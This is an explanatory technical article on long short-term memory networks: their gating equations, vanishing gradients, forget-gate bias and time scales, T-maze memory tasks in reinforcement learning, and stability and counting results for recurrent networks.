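# Long short-term memory networks and the limits of learned memory in sequential decision-making

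## How an LSTM works and why some decisions need memory

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a fixed-size set of values from each step to the next. Learned gates control how much of the old content stays, how much new content enters, and how much of the stored content the rest of the network receives. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed it in the 1990s for problems in which an early input determines the right output many steps later. Engineers have since applied it to speech, handwriting and translation, and to agents that play games or move robots. When an agent's next action depends on something it saw or did long before and can no longer see, the LSTM serves as its memory.

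### Recurrent networks

An ordinary neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on examples, uses a loss function to measure how far each output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, gives that direction. An ordinary network processes each input separately, so if it is given the ninth frame of a video and then the tenth, the ninth has no effect on its output for the tenth.

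A recurrent network adds a loop. At step $t$ it receives the new input $x_t$ together with its own state from the step before, $h_{t-1}$, and computes a new state from both. The simplest version, as Ghojogh and Ghodsi (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, write it, is

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

$W$ and $U$ are matrices of weights, $b$ is a vector of constant offsets, and tanh maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1. The network uses the same $W$, $U$ and $b$ at every step, so it can process a sequence of any length. Because $h_{t-1}$ depends on the earlier inputs, $h_t$ can depend on the whole sequence so far.

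A recurrent network stores information in its weights and its activations. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, call the weights long-term memory because they change slowly during training. They use "short-term memory" for the activations, which are the values the network computes as it processes a sequence. The LSTM gets its name because its short-term memory can last a long time.

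A simple recurrent network is bad at retaining information over many steps. At each step, it multiplies its whole state by the weight matrix $W$, adds the new input and squashes the result, which disturbs whatever the state held. It is also hard to train over long sequences, because the error signal usually shrinks towards zero as it passes back through many steps (the vanishing gradient problem).

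### The LSTM equations

An LSTM carries two vectors forward. The cell state $c_t$ is the main store. The hidden state $h_t$ is the part of the store that the rest of the network sees at step $t$. Together they make up the recurrent state, which is everything that passes from one step to the next. In the form that is now common, the update reads:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)$$
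$$o_t = \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + U_c x_t + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

$\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry.

The first three lines compute the gates from the new input and the previous hidden state. Each gate has its own weights, so the three can take different values given the same inputs. The fourth line computes the candidate value $\tilde{c}_t$, which is what the network would add to the cell state if the input gate were fully open. In the fifth line, the forget gate $f_t$ scales the old cell state, the input gate $i_t$ scales the candidate, and the network adds the two results. An entry of $f_t$ near 1 keeps the old content of that cell, and an entry near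 0 erases it. The last line computes the hidden state, using the output gate $o_t$ to control how much of each cell's content to include.

The addition in the fifth line is the main difference from the simple recurrent network. While the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, the old value passes from step to step unchanged, however much the inputs vary.

An LSTM with $p$ cells and $d$ inputs has $4(p^2 + pd + p)$ weights, regardless of the sequence length.

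### One cell through four steps

A single cell shows what the gates do. Suppose it has to remember a cue, coded as +1 or −1, and suppose the gates sit exactly at 0 or 1. (A real sigmoid only comes close to those values.)

| Step | Cell before | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell after | Output gate | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
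| 2. Hold | +1 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Overwrite | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Read | −1 | 1 | 0 | +0.7 | −1 | 1 | −0.76 |

At step 1 the input gate opens and the cue +1 enters the cell. At step 2 an irrelevant input produces a candidate of −0.4, but the input gate is shut and the cell keeps its +1. This step could repeat any number of times with the same result. At step 3 a new cue arrives, the forget gate drops to 0, which erases the old value, and the input gate lets in −1. The output gate stays shut through step 3, so the hidden state remains 0 and gives the rest of the network no information about what the cell holds. At step 4 the output gate opens and the hidden state becomes tanh(−1), about −0.76.

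If the forget gate had stayed at 1 during step 3, the cell would have added the new cue to the old one and ended at 0, the same value as an empty cell. Adding is useful for some tasks, such as keeping a count, but here it would erase both cues.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built the 1997 LSTM cell around a unit connected to itself with a weight of exactly 1 and no squashing function. They called this the constant error carousel because the training signal can travel back along it without shrinking. On its own, the unit learns badly. The same incoming weight has to let in the cue and keep out the distractions that follow, so training pushes it in opposite directions. The outgoing weight has the same conflict between using the stored value and leaving other units undisturbed. The input and output gates resolve these conflicts by controlling what the paper calls "write operations" and "read operations".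 The cell had no forget gate to erase its contents, but Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reset the network's activations after every training sequence, so old content had little time to build up.

Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) pointed out in *Learning to Forget* that when the input is one continuous stream with no marked ends, an LSTM's cell state can grow without limit until the network breaks down. The 1997 LSTM failed on continual versions of benchmark problems that it had solved in segmented form. Gers and colleagues added a forget gate, which lets the cell learn when to reset itself, and the network then solved the continual versions easily.

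In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) removed or altered one component at a time and trained the resulting eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, in 5,400 runs. None clearly beat the standard design, and the most critical parts were the forget gate and the tanh applied to the cell state before output. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, also appears repeatedly in the literature on agents. It couples the forget and input gates into one and keeps one state vector instead of two.

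### Decisions that depend on the past

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward, and it aims to earn the most reward over time. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy, which in current systems is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action.

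In some tasks, the present observation is all the agent needs. In noughts and crosses, the board shows everything relevant to the next move, and the order in which the players filled the squares doesn't matter. In other tasks, the current observation does not reveal everything relevant to the decision, a condition called partial observability. For example, a single snapshot of a moving pole shows its angle but not how fast it is falling. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines partial observability by comparing two forecasts of the next observation and the reward. One forecast uses only the present observation and action, and the other uses the interaction history, which is the sequence of observations and actions up to the present step. If the two forecasts differ, the history contains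 information that the present observation lacks.

Memory can recover only information that was in the agent's history. Tao and colleagues use the game of Battleship, in which a player fires at a grid to sink ships it cannot see. In one version, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. An agent with perfect memory would know every square it had fired at and the result of each shot. It would play much better, but the positions of the remaining ships would still be hidden.

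The standard minimal test is the T-maze, which Bakker used in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001) to try out LSTMs as the memory of a learning agent. The agent starts at one end of a corridor and must walk to a junction at the other, then turn north or south to reach a goal placed at random on one side. A road sign, visible only at the start, shows which side. Bakker coded the observations as three bits: 011 or 110 at the start, depending on the goal, 101 in the rest of the corridor, and 010 at the junction. The correct turn earns a reward of 4 and the wrong one −0.1. Standing still also earns −0.1. He varied the length of the corridor from 5 to 70 steps.

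Take a policy that sees only the present. At the junction its observation is 010 whichever way the sign pointed, so it must turn north with the same probability $p$ in both cases. When the goal is north, it succeeds with probability $p$; when the goal is south, with probability $1-p$. The two cases are equally common, so its success rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever the value of $p$. No amount of training changes this, and neither does a larger network. With Bakker's rewards such a policy earns 1.95 on average for its turn, against 4 for an agent that remembers. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, use a version in which the right turn is worth 1 and any dawdling in the corridor costs a little, and there the best memoryless policy earns 0.5 and the best policy overall 1.0.

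Poor memory can also change what an agent does before the junction. In the simulations of *More Than Irrational* (2025), the cue was an object in a side room that the agent had to choose to visit. An agent with perfect memory looked once and then walked to the matching goal. One with a 40% chance of losing its memory learned to collect extra observations of the object, and one with a 70% chance went back to check after it had forgotten. The agent with no memory skipped the room and guessed, since visiting was no use if it could not remember the object.

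The 50% ceiling holds only if the current observation contains no information about the cue. This is easy to guarantee in a grid but harder with a physical robot. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, warn that a policy with no internal memory can store a cue in the robot's pose, by holding the arm slightly differently for each case and later using the difference to tell which cue it saw.

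The T-maze is especially useful because the score of an agent without memory is known in advance, whereas many tasks that hide information have no such baseline. Tao and colleagues trained agents on simulated walking robots with part of the state masked. On several tasks, recurrent agents with masked observations outscored memoryless agents that saw the full state. Recovering the missing information cannot explain this gap, because the memoryless agents already had that information, so some other property of the recurrent networks must account for it.

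### A fixed-size state in place of a growing history

The most direct remedy for partial observability is to also give the policy a window of recent history, such as the last $k$ observations and actions. This works for the falling pole, whose speed can be calculated from two successive positions. It fails in any T-maze whose corridor is longer than the window. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also take a window of limited length as input, though it can be very long.

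The policy could instead take the entire history as input, but the history gets longer with every step, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially. Bakker's maze has four observations and four actions. A history that ends at step 10 contains ten observations and nine actions, so there are $4^{19}$ conceivable histories, about 275 billion. Most could never occur in the maze, and the correct turn depends on only one bit of the history.

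A recurrent policy replaces the history with a recurrent state of fixed size. With an LSTM as the memory, it computes

$$(h_t, c_t) = \mathrm{LSTM}(x_t, h_{t-1}, c_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the current observation, often together with the previous action, and $\pi$ is the part of the network that turns the hidden state into action probabilities. Ni and colleagues gave their LSTM agents 128 cells per layer. A single such layer carries 256 numbers forward at step 10 and still 256 at step 10,000. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) treats a recurrent policy as the default choice for tasks that require an agent to integrate information over time. On the usual reading, which Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, describe and then partly dispute, the state approximates a belief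 state, meaning the probability of each possible state of the world given the history.

Compressing the past in this way raises a question of capacity, which is what the state can hold, and a question of learning, which is whether training finds out what to keep. The T-maze shows how far apart they can lie, because for this task one can write down the weights by hand. One cell is enough. Set all the recurrent weights to zero, so that the gates respond only to the current observation, and fix the forget gate almost fully open with an offset of 10. Then give the three observation bits these weights:

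| Observation | Input gate: weights (20, 40, 20), offset −50 | Candidate: weights (−5, 0, 5) | Output gate: weights (−20, 0, −20), offset 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 011, start, goal north | σ(10) ≈ 1 | tanh(5) ≈ 1 | σ(−10) ≈ 0 |
| 110, start, goal south | σ(10) ≈ 1 | tanh(−5) ≈ −1 | σ(−10) ≈ 0 |
| 101, corridor | σ(−10) ≈ 0 | 0 | σ(−30) ≈ 0 |
| 010, junction | σ(−10) ≈ 0 | 0 | σ(10) ≈ 1 |

The table assumes that 011 means north. The cell stores the sign at the start, holds it along the corridor and outputs it at the junction. The hidden state stays close to 0 until the junction, where it jumps to about +0.76 or −0.76. A policy that walks east while the hidden state is near 0, turns north when it is clearly positive and turns south when it is clearly negative solves the maze. After 70 corridor steps, the cell still holds 0.997 of the stored value. An LSTM therefore has ample capacity for Bakker's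 task, and an agent that fails at it has failed to learn the solution.

Other tasks require more memory, and the amount changes as the task proceeds. Li and colleagues describe a robot that sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to place it in, and then waits. While it waits, its correct action depends on neither cue, but it must remember both, which takes two bits if each cue has two equally likely values. After the grasp it needs only one bit, and after the placement none. If the slot will be shown again before the robot needs it, the robot doesn't have to remember that bit at all. They also built a task with up to 512 possible hidden masses for the object. The mass altered how the arm moved but never what the expert demonstrator did, so remembering it required zero bits. The memory a task requires therefore depends on the decisions ahead, and the complexity of the world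 predicts it poorly. When those decisions depend on many details, the fixed size of the state can become a constraint, and *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) lists it among the limitations of recurrent networks, as a bottleneck on the flow of information.

Learning what to keep is a matter of the training method. The standard one, backpropagation through time, treats the steps of a sequence as the layers of one very deep network that all share the same weights. After running forward through the sequence, the procedure passes the error at each output backwards through the steps, and at each step it works out how a small change in the weights there would have altered the later error. It then adds up these contributions and adjusts the weights. Going back to the very beginning costs memory and time that grow with the length of the sequence, so practitioners usually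 stop after a fixed number of steps; this is truncated backpropagation through time. Truncation limits the training signal and leaves the state alone. If the cut comes after 20 steps and the cue appeared 50 steps ago, the recurrent state may still contain the cue, but the error at the junction cannot reach the step at which the input gate should have opened. (The LSTM of 1997 used a different cut: Hochreiter and Schmidhuber let the error travel back indefinitely inside the cells and stopped it wherever it would have left them.)

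The agent also does not know at first that the sign matters. According to Bakker, the difficulty is discovering the link between a piece of information and the much later moment when it becomes relevant, with distracting observations and actions in between. Early in training, the agent wanders to the junction by a different route each time, taking far more steps than necessary. The number of steps between the sign and the reward becomes constant only once the agent walks there reliably.

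Li and colleagues trained a recurrent memory of their own design, with a small set of discrete states, to imitate an expert. On a test that required remembering two or three bits over a delay of 100 steps, none of 32 training runs met their standard for success, even though the memory had enough states for the task. The same kind of training worked more often at shorter delays.

*Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, October 2026) complicates the second question. Wang, He and Jin left the recurrent part of their agents at its random initial weights and trained only the layers around it. For one GRU agent, this cut the number of trained weights from 1,119,746 to 331,778. These agents could recall inputs over hundreds of steps and performed about as well as fully trained ones on most tasks, with modest losses on a few. A random recurrent network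 apparently keeps enough of its past inputs for the trained layers to pick out the cue, even though it was never trained to select which inputs to keep. They tested GRUs and a linear recurrent network but no LSTMs, though they cite earlier work in which agents with frozen random LSTMs learned to time intervals. They also cite a study in which agents with frozen networks, including GRUs, failed at tasks that required keeping a count. Updating a running total may well depend more on training the recurrent weights than recalling a cue does.

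## Theory: how long a gated cell can hold and learn a signal

In his 1991 diploma thesis, Hochreiter analyzed how the error changes as it propagates back to the step where an early cue appeared. The design of the LSTM follows from that analysis.

### Why the error shrinks or explodes

Take a single unit that feeds back into itself with weight $w$. Its activation is $y_t = \phi(\mathrm{net}_t)$, where $\mathrm{net}_t$ is $w\,y_{t-1}$ plus whatever else arrives, and $\phi$ is a squashing function with slope $\phi'$. A small change in $y_{t-1}$ changes $y_t$ by $\phi'(\mathrm{net}_t)\,w$ times as much. Over $q$ steps these factors multiply:

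$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial y_{t-q}} = \prod_{m=0}^{q-1} \phi'(\mathrm{net}_{t-m})\, w$$

Backpropagation through time scales the error by the same product. Over 100 steps, the error shrinks to 0.00003 of its original size if every factor is 0.9, and grows about 14,000-fold if every factor is 1.1.

Hochreiter's units used the logistic sigmoid, whose slope is at most 0.25, reached at zero. Each step back in time therefore multiplies the error by at most $|w|/4$ in magnitude, so the error shrinks whenever $|w|$ is below 4. With a weight of 2 it at least halves at every step, and over the 70 steps of Bakker's longest corridor it falls to about $10^{-21}$ of its original size or less.

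Raising the weight usually fails too, because a large weight pushes the unit into the flat part of the sigmoid. A unit with a self-weight of 8 and no other input settles at 0.9997, where the slope is about 0.0003 and the factor is about 0.003, far worse than before. An offset of −4 would put the same unit at 0.5, where the factor is 2 and the error doubles every step. A higher learning rate does not help either, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber point out, because it increases the contributions of recent and distant steps in equal proportion.

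In a network of $n$ units, the total error sent back is a sum over all possible paths, each with its own product. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber show that if every weight is smaller in size than some $w_{\max} < 4/n$, then after $q$ steps the error is at most $n\tau^q$ times its original size, where $\tau = n w_{\max}/4 < 1$. Networks with tanh units follow the same product rule, but tanh has a maximum slope of 1, so the weight threshold for a single unit falls from 4 to 1.

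Exploding gradients are easier to handle than vanishing ones. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) proposed clipping, which scales the gradient down before the weight update when its overall size exceeds a threshold, but this does not help with gradients that have already vanished.

### A linear unit with a self-weight of 1

The error stays constant if $\phi'(\mathrm{net}_t)\,w = 1$ at every step, whatever the value of $\mathrm{net}_t$. The slope must then be the same everywhere, which makes $\phi$ a straight line, $\phi(x) = x/w$. Feeding the unit its own output gives

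$$y_{t+1} = \phi(w\,y_t) = y_t$$

so the condition that preserves the error also preserves the stored value. The constant error carousel is the simplest case, with $\phi(x) = x$ and $w = 1$.

An isolated carousel is useless because nothing can enter it. If an input $x_t$ feeds it through a weight $v$, then after $T$ steps it contains $v\sum_t x_t$. Suppose the first input is a cue of +1 or −1, and the next 70 are distractions, each +1 or −1 at random. The distractions add up to a typical size of $\sqrt{70} \approx 8.4$, much larger than the cue. Training can only adjust $v$, which scales the cue and the distractions equally. This is the input weight conflict. With an input gate, the cell holds $v\sum_t i_t x_t$ instead, and if the gate is 1 at the cue and 0 afterwards, the cell holds only the cue, scaled by $v$.

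The output weight conflict is the same difficulty in reading from a cell. A network usually learns the short-range part of a task first. When a cell later starts to store something, its outgoing weight, which is the same at every time step, carries the partly learned memory into outputs that were already correct, and training then reduces the weight. A closed output gate prevents this by keeping the memory out of those outputs.

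The gates also control where errors go. The output gate scales an error as it enters the cell, and the input gate scales it again as it leaves. In between, the error travels back along the carousel unscaled, whether for ten steps or a thousand. This design allowed the original LSTM to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps in artificial tests.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber identified two problems that could still arise early in training. First, if a cell's inputs mostly have the same sign, its content drifts to a large value, where the output squashing function is almost flat. For tanh, the slope at 5 is 0.0002, so hardly any error flows back into the cell. They countered this by starting the input gate nearly closed. Second, the network can at first reduce its error without storing anything, so it may use the cells as constant offsets and take a long time to release them. Giving the output gates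 negative initial biases of different sizes brings the cells into use one after another.

### What the forget gate changes

With a forget gate, the part of a value stored at step $t-k$ that remains at step $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-k}} = f_t\, f_{t-1} \cdots f_{t-k+1}$$

along the direct path through the cell. The same product scales the error on its way back, as *ITNet* (2026) sets out in its treatment of the LSTM. A cell that loses its content also loses the training signal that could have taught it to keep the content.

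If the gate has a constant value $f$, the cell keeps a fraction $f^k$ of its stored value after $k$ steps and loses half of it after $\ln 0.5/\ln f$ steps. The table gives this half-life for several gate values, along with the net input that produces each. Early in training, when the weights are small, the net input is roughly the gate's offset, or bias.

| Net input to the forget gate | Gate value | Half-life in steps | Fraction left after 70 steps |
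|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | $10^{-21}$ |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.2 | $3 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 2 | 0.88 | 5.5 | 0.0001 |
| 2.2 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.0006 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 69 | 0.49 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 693 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 15,000 | 0.997 |

The common default forget-gate bias of 1 gives a half-life of about two steps. In a 70-step corridor, an LSTM initialized this way receives almost no signal through its cells about the sign at the start. Training would first have to raise the gate value for some other reason, such as a shorter dependency in the same data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the reach of a well-trained LSTM at several hundred steps. A half-life of 300 steps requires a gate value of about 0.998.

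One step with the gate at 0.01 also shrinks the product of gate values as much as 458 steps at 0.99. A cell that holds a cue must therefore keep its gate high at every step until the cue is needed, including steps with observations that did not appear in training.

*ITNet* also gives the training signal for the gates. The forget gate's signal is the product of the error at the cell, the old content $c_{t-1}$, and the slope of the sigmoid, $f_t(1-f_t)$, so the gate receives no signal when the cell is empty ($c_{t-1} = 0$). The input gate receives a signal about a distant error only if the forget gates have let the error through. Learning to write to the cell is therefore hard without learning to keep its content, and vice versa. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at a gate value of 0.5 but only 0.001 at 0.999, so a gate that starts very close to 1 moves slowly in either direction.

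### Time warping and the right bias

Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, started instead by asking what a recurrent network needs to handle data that run slower or faster than before, and from this they derived both gates and a rule for the bias. An ordinary recurrent network handles such changes badly. For example, inserting a fixed number of blanks between the inputs can make an easy task impossible.

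Their argument is simplest in continuous time. Write $N(t) = \tanh(W h(t) + U x(t) + b)$ for the new state that an ordinary network would compute. The equation

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = N(t) - h(t)$$

describes the same network, because a step of size 1 gives $h(t+1) \approx h(t) + N(t) - h(t) = N(t)$. Now let the data run at a speed $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each input lasts ten steps. For the state to pass through the same values as before, only more slowly, its rate of change must shrink by the same factor, so that $dh/dt = \alpha N(t) - \alpha h(t)$. A step of size 1 then gives

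$$h_{t+1} = \alpha N_t + (1-\alpha)\, h_t$$

This is a leaky network, which keeps a fraction $1-\alpha$ of its old state at each step. If the speed varies, so that the data follow some increasing function $c(t)$ of time, the constant $\alpha$ becomes the derivative $dc/dt$. Nobody knows that derivative in advance, so the network has to estimate it from the inputs with a learned function $g_t$:

$$h_{t+1} = g_t N_t + (1-g_t)\, h_t$$

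Here $g_t$ acts as an input gate and $1-g_t$ as a forget gate. Since $g_t$ must lie between 0 and 1, a sigmoid is a natural choice. Giving each unit its own $g_t$ lets one network have several time scales.

While $g_t$ stays near a value $g$, the state retains information for about $1/g$ steps. To remember over about $T$ steps, a cell therefore needs $g \approx 1/T$ and a forget gate near $1 - 1/T$. If the inputs and hidden values average around zero, the gate sits near $\sigma(b_f)$, and solving $\sigma(b_f) = 1 - 1/T$ gives

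$$b_f = \log(T-1)$$

A bias of 1 corresponds to $T \approx 3.7$ and a bias of 2 to $T \approx 8.4$, so these defaults work for medium-length dependencies but fail on long ones. For $T = 100$, the rule gives a bias of 4.6, which has a half-life of 69 steps in the table.

Tallec and Ollivier recommend drawing a different $T$ for each cell, uniformly up to the longest dependency expected, and setting the input gate's bias to $-b_f$. This method, which they call chrono initialization, improved learning most on artificial tasks with long delays. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already arrived at a negative input-gate bias by a different argument, as a remedy for drift. Training can change both the forget-gate and input-gate biases from their initial values.

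The derivation holds for data that slow down, but if time speeds up so much that the inputs change faster than the network takes steps, the network misses information. The invariance also belongs to the class of gated networks as a whole, and *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) warns that an individual network may need very different weights to match the warped data. Tallec and Ollivier are more optimistic because $W$, $U$ and $b$ are the same in the original and warped equations, so in principle only $g$ has to adapt. The derivation also ties the two gates together, while a standard LSTM lets them vary independently. The link between the forget gate and the time scale seems to hold more broadly than the derivation. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) cites an analysis by Ohno and Kumagai in which the forget gate still dominates the time scale of the hidden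 state under more general conditions.

### Gradients that pass through the gates

The product of forget gates describes only the direct path. In a full LSTM the cell's content also affects the hidden state, the hidden state affects the gates at the next step, and the gates affect the cell. For a network with one cell, the change in $c_t$ caused by a small change in $c_{t-1}$ is

$$f_t + \big[\,c_{t-1} f_t(1-f_t) W_f + \tilde{c}_t\, i_t(1-i_t) W_i + i_t(1-\tilde{c}_t^2) W_c\,\big]\; o_{t-1}\big(1-\tanh^2 c_{t-1}\big)$$

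(There is one more route, through the output gate of the following step, which the formula leaves out.)

The bracketed term can be positive or negative and of any size. Suppose the cell holds 1, the output gate is fully open, the forget gate is at 0.88, and a steady input of 0.12 per step replaces what the cell forgets. Let the recurrent weight $W_f$ be 8, with the gate's offset set to match, and let $W_i$ and $W_c$ be 0. The factor is then $0.88 + 0.35 = 1.23$, and the error grows about 36,000 times over 50 steps. With $W_f = -8$ the factor is 0.53, and about $10^{-14}$ of the error is left after 50 steps, compared with 0.002 if only the forget gate acted on it. The 1997 method avoided both cases by truncating the error wherever it left a cell. Both can occur under ordinary backpropagation through time, so practitioners clip the gradients of LSTMs too.

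How much these indirect routes matter depends on the weights from the hidden state to the gates. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, found that in freshly initialised GRUs these weights are small enough to ignore the indirect routes, but training can change that. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, found that the gradients of LSTMs trained to predict text vanished with distance both at initialisation and throughout training, though more slowly than in simple recurrent networks.

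### Limits on networks that forget

Miller and Hardt also proved a general limit. They call a recurrent network stable if there is a number $\lambda < 1$ such that any two states move closer together by at least that factor at every step, given the same input:

$$\lVert F(h, x) - F(h', x)\rVert \le \lambda\, \lVert h - h'\rVert$$

where $F$ computes the next state. Such a network gradually loses all trace of where it started. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, a copy that starts from zero and reads only the last $k$ inputs ends within $\varepsilon$ of the full network's state, provided that

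$$k \ge \log_{1/\lambda}\!\left(\frac{L B}{(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

$B$ bounds the size of the inputs, and $L$ bounds how strongly one input can move the state. A stable recurrent network therefore behaves almost like a network that sees only a fixed window of recent inputs, with a small error. The result also extends to training. If the step size shrinks over time, gradient descent on the full network and on the windowed copy leads to nearly the same predictions.

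How restrictive the theorem is depends on how far $\lambda$ is below 1. With $LB = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the window is 66 steps for $\lambda = 0.9$ and 917 for $\lambda = 0.99$. The hand-built cell that solves the T-maze, with its forget gate at 0.99995, is also stable in this sense, but its window is about 320,000 steps, so the theorem rules out nothing of practical interest for that cell.

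Miller and Hardt give conditions that guarantee an LSTM is stable when several steps are taken together. The inputs must be bounded, the forget gate must never exceed some $f_{\max} < 1$, and the recurrent weights must be small. If $f_{\max}$ is 0.99, the absolute values of the recurrent weights into any one forget gate must sum to less than 0.0001. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an LSTM that violates them may still be stable.

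They then trained LSTMs with and without the constraint. The results were the same on music and nearly the same on labelling the words of airline queries, where the stable network had an F1 score of 94.6 against 95.1. The stable LSTM was clearly worse at predicting words, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 113.2 against 95.7. But the unconstrained networks were stable on real text. When two copies of a network start in different states and read the same text, their states move closer together over blocks of about 80 characters, or about 100 words. Miller and Hardt conjecture that feed-forward networks can always approximate recurrent networks trained in practice. Their evidence comes from text and music, where recent inputs carry most of the useful information, so it has little bearing on tasks that reward only recalling something distant.

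Under the statistical definition used in *Do RNN and LSTM have Long Memory?* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020), a time series has long memory if the covariances between its values at different distances add up to infinity, and short memory if they add up to a finite positive number. The paper proves that a series has short memory when an LSTM generates it on its own, with each output plus random noise serving as the next input. The proof assumes that the forget gates stay below some bound less than 1, that the inputs are scaled to between −1 and 1, and that the noise can take any value and has finite variance.

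The word "short" is misleading here. A series whose correlation at distance $k$ is $0.999^k$ has short memory, while one whose correlation is $k^{-0.4}$ has long memory. Yet at a distance of 1,000 steps, the short-memory series still has a correlation of 0.37 and the long-memory series only 0.06. The order reverses much further out, and at 10,000 steps the correlations are 0.00005 and 0.025. The theorem describes how correlation decays at very large distances, which may not matter to an agent that needs to hold a cue for 500 steps.

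The setting also excludes outside input. Zhao and colleagues assumed this because long memory in the input would carry over into the output and confound the test. An agent constantly receives new observations, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. For networks with outside input, Zhao and colleagues propose a separate definition based on how slowly the influence of old inputs fades, and they add a filter to the LSTM that lets this influence fade polynomially. *Long-Memory Reservoir Computing for Data-Scarce Dengue Forecasting* (2026) applies the statistical definition to echo state networks, which are recurrent networks whose recurrent weights stay random. These networks also have short memory when they run on their own output.

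Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, put numbers on the trade-off. He considered forecasting targets in which the influence of an input $j$ steps back falls as $j^{-\alpha}$, a power law, with $\alpha > 1$. If a recurrent network contracts by a factor $\rho < 1$ at every step, the influence of old inputs on its forecast falls at least as fast as $\rho^{\,j-1}$, so it must miss part of the tail. To bring the forecasting error down to $\tau$, the network must satisfy

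$$-\log \rho \;\le\; C\,\tau^{1/(2\alpha-1)} \log(e/\tau)$$

for some constant $C$. Near-perfect forecasts force $\rho$ towards 1, the edge of stability. Getting there is necessary, and Song stresses that it does not guarantee accuracy. In his experiments a linear state-space model, a recurrent network whose units each decay at their own rate, kept improving as $\rho$ approached 1, while a gated network stopped improving early.

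One of his control experiments shows that the difficulty comes from the mismatch in time scales, not from power laws themselves. With $\rho$ fixed, the linear model left 0.0007% of the variance unexplained for an exponential target that decayed at rate $\rho$, 1.1% for a power-law target, and 4.5% for an exponential target that decayed more slowly.

Song also proved that a linear network can approximate a power law by a sum of exponentials with only about $\log^2(1/\tau)$ units. This small number of units may be one reason why spreading the forget biases over many time scales works well. However, the theorem covers linear states, and the question remains open for gated networks.

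### Counting

The limits above all assume forget gates strictly below 1. A sigmoid never reaches 1 in exact arithmetic, but in the usual 32-bit floating-point format, $\sigma(x)$ rounds to exactly 1 once $x$ exceeds about 17. A cell whose gate has rounded to 1 no longer contracts, so it can hold a value indefinitely or add to it.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, used this to distinguish the LSTM from the GRU. When the forget and input gates are both 1, an LSTM cell adds its candidate value to its content at every step. A candidate of +1 raises the count by one, a candidate of −1 lowers it by one, and setting both gates to 0 resets it to zero. These operations need only gates and candidates at the ends of their ranges, where training can easily hold them.

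A GRU's update is $h_t = z_t h_{t-1} + (1-z_t)\tilde{h}_t$, where the candidate state $\tilde{h}_t$ lies between −1 and 1. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate, so it stays in that range. To count, the GRU would have to fit ever more distinct values into this range by setting its gates to exact intermediate values, and finite precision limits how many it can represent. A simple recurrent network with a squashing function has the same problem. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks of finite precision recognise exactly the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can check.

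Finite-state machines cannot check whether a string consists of $n$ copies of the letter a followed by $n$ copies of b, because $n$ has no upper limit. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU on this task, each with a 10-dimensional state and with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM used one cell to count and worked up to $n = 256$. The GRU began accepting strings with one b too many at $n = 39$, well within its training range. On random test strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%, and on a harder task with three letters they scored 98.6% and 86.9%.

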